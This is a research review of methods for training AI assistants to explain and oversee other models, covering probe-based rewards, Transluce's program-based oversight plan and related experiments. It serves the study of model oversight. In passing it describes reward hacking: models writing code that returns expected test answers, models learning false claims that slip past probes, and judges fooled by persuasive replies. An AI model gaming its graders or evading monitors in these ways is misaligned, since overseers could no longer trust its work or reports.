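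More broadly, models learn to exploit their graders. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that a model can find flaws more easily in a learned reward than in a program's check. But a model can also exploit a program's check, for example by writing code that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) is based on the idea that checking an answer can be easier than producing it, but this may not be true of explanations of a model's behaviour. Judge models were unreliable both when Karvonen and colleagues used them to check explanations and when Bauer and colleagues used them to reward activation oracles.

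### Rewards read from a model's activations

A reward can also be based on a model's activations. *Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes using probes to reduce the number of false claims that Gemma-3-12B makes in long factual answers. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 check claims with web search, then trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. One probe finds claims that might be false and another judges them. Gemma then corrects or withdraws the claim, and two more probes grade what it wrote to provide the reward.

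This is much cheaper than having a model check every claim. Training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500. Goodfire estimates that the same money would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

By the company's own measurements, false claims fell by 58% on 999 held-out prompts. That figure is for the whole system, in which the probes keep running after training and select the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only about 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. About 35 came from corrections in the text making later errors less likely, and 12.5 came from fixing individual claims. Without any reinforcement learning, adding corrections to the original model's answers reduced false claims by about 25 points through their effect on later text.

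The probes read a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model in training can't earn reward by changing its own activations. It can still learn to write false claims that the frozen copy represents as true, which the probes may miss. The probes also probably share Gemini's mistakes. Goodfire found that the probes still worked on the trained model, which is good evidence that this training didn't make them useless, though longer training might.

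In principle, a developer could reward explanations in the same way, using a probe that detects whether an explanation is true. But somebody would have to label explanations as true or false to train the probe, which is the original problem. The activations would also have to contain the answer. They plausibly do for many facts about the world, but Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations did not improve predictions about what caused a natural behaviour.

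### What applies to explaining models

None of this section's cross-domain studies trained a model to explain another model. But RLVR works the same way in any subject, so an assistant rewarded for yes/no answers about edits gets no direct reward for a good explanation, and learns nothing from questions it never gets right. The weaknesses of rubric graders are also relevant, because a developer would use these graders to score written explanations. Goodfire's result is relevant to whether activations can supply a reward, but it concerns the truth of factual claims, not the causes of behaviour.

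The evidence on transfer from mathematics is only an analogy. It makes some spread to open-ended explanation plausible, but the size of the gains in conversation is a poor guide to how large that spread would be. Models have probably seen far less text about why particular models behave as they do than about mathematics. If Cheng, Hao and colleagues are right about the role of original training, explaining models may be more like their logic puzzles, on which models barely improved without direct practice. Researchers have begun to try RLVR on overseeing models and on recovering synthetic programs, which are closer to interpretability than mathematics is.

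## A proposal to turn open questions into programs that can be run

RLVR needs an automatic check for every answer, and a question such as "does this model treat some users differently?" has none. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a research plan from July 2026, proposes to supply the check by writing the question as a Python program. The program changes something about the target model, such as its prompt, activations or training data, and measures the effect. Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote the plan, warns that many of its details may change.

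The plan rests on the hypothesis that answering any well-defined oversight question, the kind an auditor would ask about a model, amounts to inferring some outputs of such a program from the others. If this is true, training an assistant on the single task of predicting programs' outputs would prepare it for all of these questions. Steinhardt supports the hypothesis with worked examples. It would be hard to refute, because a defender could reply to any counterexample that the question wasn't well defined. A better test is how often people can write a useful program for a question they care about.

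### From a question to a program

One of the examples asks whether a model treats users differently once it infers something about their identity. The simplest version just tells the model who the user is. The target answers each request twice, once as written and once with a sender's address at Anthropic above it, and a judge model compares the replies. Simplified and with different names, the program is:

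```
def compare_treatment(kind_of_request, trait):
    scores = []
    for request in write_requests(kind_of_request, number=20):
        anonymous = target(request)
        identified = target(anthropic_address + request)
        scores.append(judge(anonymous, identified, trait))
    output(average(scores) > 0.7)
    output(kind_of_request)
    output(trait)
```

The first input might be "questions about debugging code" and the second "technical detail". A language model writes 20 requests from the first input. If the judge finds more technical detail in the identified user's reply for 16 of the 20 requests, the average is 0.8 and the program outputs `True`.

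Someone who already suspects this difference can run the program and find out. But the original question leaves both inputs open, because the auditor wants to know which requests the model treats differently and in what way. In the plan, this becomes a question about the program: if it output `True`, what were the inputs? For a kind of request $k$ and a trait $t$, Bayes' rule gives:

$$P(k,t\mid\text{True})\;\propto\;P(k,t)\;P(\text{True}\mid k,t)$$

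As an invented example, suppose there are only three possible pairs.

| Kind of request and trait | Starting probability | Chance of `True` | Probability given `True` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging, technical detail | 20% | 90% | 58% |
| AI policy, caution | 30% | 40% | 39% |
| Recipes, length | 50% | 2% | 3% |

The 2% is about what chance would produce if the address made no difference and the judge picked a reply at random. A search through thousands of pairs would therefore turn up some flukes, but the auditor could discard most of the flukes by rerunning the program with new requests. This is an advantage over a written explanation because the auditor doesn't have to trust the assistant that proposed the pair.

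Nobody can list all the real possibilities, so the assistant has to learn to generate likely ones. Language models predict text from left to right, so the program outputs its inputs last, even though it uses them first. An assistant that sees `True` and predicts the next outputs is inferring the inputs from the result.

### When the model has to guess who the user is

Steinhardt's fuller version leaves the user's identity unstated. A language model writes pairs of conversation openings, with incidental details suggesting that the user is an AI engineer in one and a journalist in the other. Both openings lead to the same neutral request.

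The program then measures what the target has inferred and whether it treats the users differently. For the first, the program sends follow-up messages and has a judge decide which profession the replies seem to assume. The average probability of "AI engineer" must be more than 0.7 higher after the engineer's opening than after the journalist's. For the second, another judge compares some trait across the replies to the neutral request, and its average score must exceed 0.4. The unknown inputs are the kind of opening, the kind of follow-up message and the trait.

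This example shows how easily a program can fail to test the question it was written to answer. The judges score from 0 to 1, so a judge that detects no difference between two replies would presumably return about 0.5, which is above the 0.4 threshold. The program could then output `True` for a model that treats both users the same. Raising the threshold would fix this, but an auditor who looked only at the result might never notice the problem.

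Another problem, which no threshold can fix, is that the target may infer the user's profession and give different replies without the inference causing the difference. For example, if the engineer's opening mentions a graphics driver, the target may answer more technically because of the topic rather than the inferred profession. To test the causal claim, the program would have to change what the target infers without changing the text, perhaps by editing its activations. The plan allows such interventions, but someone has to realise that the question needs one.

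### Learning from 100,000 programs

In the first phase of training, the assistant would learn to predict the outputs of about 100,000 programs, each run on about 10,000 inputs. That comes to roughly a billion examples and a trillion tokens, which Steinhardt compares to the data used to pretrain models with tens of billions of parameters.

The programs would come from research papers. Steinhardt estimates that there are at least 10,000 papers on the science of machine learning, each describing about ten usable experiments. A language model would turn each description into code. In his example, Claude read a paper on steering Llama 2 and wrote a script that looks for a sycophancy direction in a Qwen model. The script didn't take its layer or test questions from the paper, so it didn't reproduce the paper's experiment. This doesn't matter for training, because the outputs come from running the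 script and not from the paper.

The plan doesn't require planted behaviour. Like CHIVE, it gets its answer keys by running experiments on the target, but it covers many more kinds of experiment. One program fine-tunes the target on a candidate dataset and looks for a behaviour that appears in less than 1% of the training examples but more than 30% of replies to other prompts. An assistant that could infer the dataset from this result could suggest what kind of training data leads to an odd habit. But it couldn't identify which data had caused the habit in a particular model, because several datasets could have the same effect.

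Choosing the inputs needs more care than writing the programs. The training inputs determine the starting probabilities in Bayes' rule, so if half of the training requests were for recipes, the assistant would learn to consider recipes likely. Steinhardt considers having a language model write the inputs or adapt them from real text such as WildChat conversations. Inputs written by a model may vary too little, and real text is difficult to adapt when a program needs related inputs. He says this step still needs testing.

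### What the reward favours

An assistant trained only on prediction would probably suggest plausible inputs but not often find rare behaviours. The next phase therefore uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this phase, the assistant can reason, submit an attempt, read the feedback and try again.

Steinhardt explains the reward with a harmless task, which is to find prompts that make a model switch spontaneously from English to another language partway through a reply. The assistant submits a probability distribution $Q$ over prompts $x$ and replies $y$, and its reward is:

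$$\text{Reward}(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\log P_0(x)+\log P_S(y\mid x)-\log Q(x,y)+\lambda J(x,y)\big]$$

- $\log P_0(x)$ is higher when the prompt resembles ordinary text. An ordinary language model can supply this probability.
- $\log P_S(y\mid x)$ is higher when the target itself would be likely to give the reply. This stops the assistant from simply writing the reply it wants.
- $-\log Q(x,y)$ rewards the assistant for spreading its probability over many examples instead of repeating one.
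- $\lambda J(x,y)$ adds $\lambda$ points when the judge finds the behaviour ($J=1$) and nothing when it doesn't ($J=0$).

The judge's term comes from a little noise deliberately added to the program. When an example doesn't show the behaviour, the program still outputs `True` with probability $e^{-\lambda}$. The log-probability of `True` is then 0 for an example that shows the behaviour and $-\lambda$ for one that doesn't, which equals $\lambda J$ apart from a constant. The best possible $Q$ is therefore the answer that Bayes' rule gives for the noisy program.

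Steinhardt describes a hypothetical run of this task with $\lambda=5$. The last column sums the terms he gives numbers for, so it omits the spread term.

| Assistant's approach | Average $J$ | $\log P_S$ | $\log P_0$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a reply in two languages | 0.09 | -13.8 | -29.7 | -43.1 |
| Mention a foreign phrase or concept | 0.44 | -5.8 | -12.4 | -16.0 |
| Use a wider range of such prompts | 0.66 | -5.2 | -12.8 | -14.7 |

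A prompt that asks for two languages fails because the switch isn't spontaneous. Asking what a grandmother's Spanish saying about food means works better, since the target might then switch to Spanish without being asked. Of the 27-point improvement between the first two approaches, less than 2 points come from the judge and the rest come from more natural prompts and replies.

A reward like this could make rare behaviours hard to find. Suppose a behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary exchanges. With $\lambda=5$, even the best possible $Q$ would show it only about 1.5% of the time, because ordinary exchanges would get nearly as much reward. With $\lambda=15$, it would show the behaviour 99.7% of the time. But raising $\lambda$ also increases the reward for fooling the judge. In the imagined run, a weaker judge scores the practice attempts and a stronger one scores the final submission,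 which should catch some of the cases where the first judge was fooled.

### Testing transfer before scaling up

Because the whole plan would be expensive, Steinhardt sets out results that he wants to see before each increase in scale.

| Stage | Approximate scale | Hoped-for result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train on one task at a time | 10,000 examples; 1–8 billion parameters | Success on easy tasks rises steadily, and harder ones begin to improve |
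| 2. Train on about 100 tasks together | 100,000 examples; 8–30 billion | With further training on a single task, the model does better than in stage 1 |
| 3. Train on more data | 1–10 million examples; 30–100 billion | With no further training on the task, the model beats simple baselines, then the stage 1 results |
| 4. Add RLVR on finding behaviours | Not specified | The model approaches evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects prompts, at the same computing cost |
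| 5. Add RLVR on several kinds of task | Not specified | Training on several kinds beats training on one |

Stages 2, 3 and 5 directly test whether skill at some checkable questions carries over to others. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because Steinhardt expects performance on any single task to stay at chance until training reaches a certain scale. So he wants tasks of varied difficulty and measures that can improve before the success rate does.

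For test questions, he suggests behaviours from *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of more than 1,300 odd patterns of behaviour drawn out by automated methods. Nobody planted these behaviours, so success on them would be good evidence about natural cases. However, an auditor could find prompts that produce a behaviour, and so learn when it happens, without knowing why.

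### Choosing the program

In the last phase, the assistant would learn to respond to questions in ordinary language. It would reply with a program, an explanation of why the program captures the question, some proposed inputs and a record of what happened when it ran the program on them. Most training examples would be synthetic. A language model would take a program from the first phase, write a question that the program answers and explain the connection. People would also write questions and rate the assistant's programs, explanations and answers, and these ratings would serve as a further reward.

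The open-ended part of the problem is therefore now the choice of program, and running the code can't show whether that choice was right. The synthetic examples may be too easy, because each question starts from a program that fits it. A person with a real question has no such program, and may not know exactly what they mean. Human raters could also prefer a convincing program to a sound one, but they can run and change a program, so they have more to judge by than they would with a written explanation. Steinhardt aims for a separate group of people to rate the programs and their explanations as accurate for a majority of questions.

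Even a sensible program can measure something slightly different from what the auditor meant. One of Steinhardt's programs tests whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer by inserting other reasoning that points to a different answer. If the model usually keeps its original answer, the program counts this as evidence that the original reasoning was only a rationalisation. But the model might keep its answer because it noticed a mistake in the inserted reasoning, which would mean it was paying close attention.

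The plan also depends on how accurate its judges are. Steinhardt writes that the training data can never be "wrong", because running the code supplies the outputs. The outputs do record what the code measured, but if a judge mistakes a persuasive false reply for an honest one, the assistant learns to predict that mistake. A commenter on *Oversight Assistants*, an earlier post about Transluce's agenda, asked how to train an assistant on tasks that are hard to verify, such as recognising cheating that fools expert programmers. Writing the task as a program doesn't help if the cheating also fools the judge inside it. The plan has some protection because judges in many of the programs make narrow decisions, such as whether a reply changes language. These should be more reliable than verdicts on whether an explanation is correct, which judges struggled with in earlier experiments.

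### Recovering code that researchers already have

Smaller experiments have tested whether language models can work out what a function does, using functions whose code the researchers have. In 2023, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced FIND, a benchmark of artificial functions on numbers and text, some with noise or exceptions. Language models could try inputs, see the outputs and describe the function in words or code. They sometimes worked out a function's structure, but tended to describe its general behaviour and miss the exceptions.

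*Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford student project by Tey and Jiang, used reinforcement learning for a similar task. In one experiment, a small coding model received inputs and outputs from a hidden program and had to write code that reproduced the outputs. The reward was the share of cases its code got right. Tey and Jiang report perfect or near-perfect recovery of 9 of 11 programs, with five perfect scores and four between 0.87 and 0.96. The untrained model had already solved two of the five programs with perfect scores, using at least one of the prompts they tried.

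These results don't show that the model learned a general skill, because Tey and Jiang used reinforcement learning to search for each program and reported the best training step. Their other experiment is a better test of transfer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 96 programs and tested it on the same 11, which it hadn't trained on. The model chose its own inputs and had up to five rounds of testing and revision. Training raised its average score from 0.28 to 0.61, with improvement on all 11 programs. The trained model also tested more edge cases, such as zero, negative numbers and empty lists, and usually reached its best score in the fourth or fifth round, whereas before training its score often peaked in the first or second.

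Practice on planted functions carried over to new planted functions, though the trained model didn't fully recover any of them. A program that converts marks to grades was especially difficult. The project's models tended to find the right structure but put a boundary in the wrong place, such as at 90 instead of 93. As in FIND, the models found the general rule more easily than the details.

Tey and Jiang also tried to write programs that reproduce the behaviour of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it whether to buy a house, given the price, the floor area and the distance to a school. The recovered program recommends a house if it costs less than $150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 units from the school. It matched Gemini's answer in 87% of held-out cases. In the other task, Gemini had to pick its favourite of two numbers, and a program that always returns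 the second number matched its choice 72% of the time.

The short program for the number task usefully summarizes a bias that nobody planted. But it is wrong about 28% of choices, and it doesn't explain why Gemini prefers the second number. The house result is harder to judge, because Tey and Jiang don't report how often Gemini answered "no". If Gemini rejected most houses, a program that always answered "no" would also have scored well. Both tasks had simple inputs and a choice of two answers, unlike most odd behaviour in conversations. Tey and Jiang also used their first method to search for the Gemini programs, rather than the agent trained on 96 artificial programs, so they didn't test whether that agent could investigate a real model.

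### Work since the plan

In September 2026, Steinhardt gave a talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, whose abstract reports initial results but no scores. The results include assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, and scaling laws that describe how performance at finding behaviours changes with scale. Transluce's *Research* page lists a November post, *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction*, so the work has extended to predicting what fine-tuning does to a model.

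The most detailed evidence comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a November 2026 paper whose code Transluce hosts. The system it describes is smaller and different, but also learns from checkable questions about a model. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant. Some training questions asked what the assistant would do next. For others, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to recognise the trait from the reply.

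They then gave the observer the misbehaviour tests on which an activation oracle had scored lower than a reader of the conversation. The observer had not been trained on any of this misbehaviour, but its average AUROC was 0.907, higher than that of any existing method they tried. An observer trained only on the hidden traits still reached 0.890. This is some of the best evidence that practice on planted cases can help with natural ones, at least for yes/no questions. Training only on predictions gave 0.878 and an equal mix of the two gave 0.904, so variety helped slightly, as Steinhardt hopes it will in stage 2.

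The benefit of reinforcement learning was less clear. The researchers used CHIVE's method to create questions about how edits would change the assistant's behaviour, and rewarded the observer for accurate probabilities. They also rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the assistant's replies. When the observer reasoned before answering, this training raised its average AUROC on the misbehaviour tests from 0.719 to 0.823, still well below its score without reasoning. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the answer format, because a written probability is coarser than the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer.

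Another of the paper's results could matter for Transluce's plan, in which the assistant can be a separate model from the target. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access, since the observer shares the assistant's weights and activations. But an external model without this training scored 0.828 just by reading the conversation, so the two models may have been poor monitors, or the training may have made them worse. The researchers studied only one target, so they couldn't swap the roles to check.

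These scores cover only yes/no judgements. The observer can also explain in its own words what the assistant did, but the researchers didn't evaluate those explanations.
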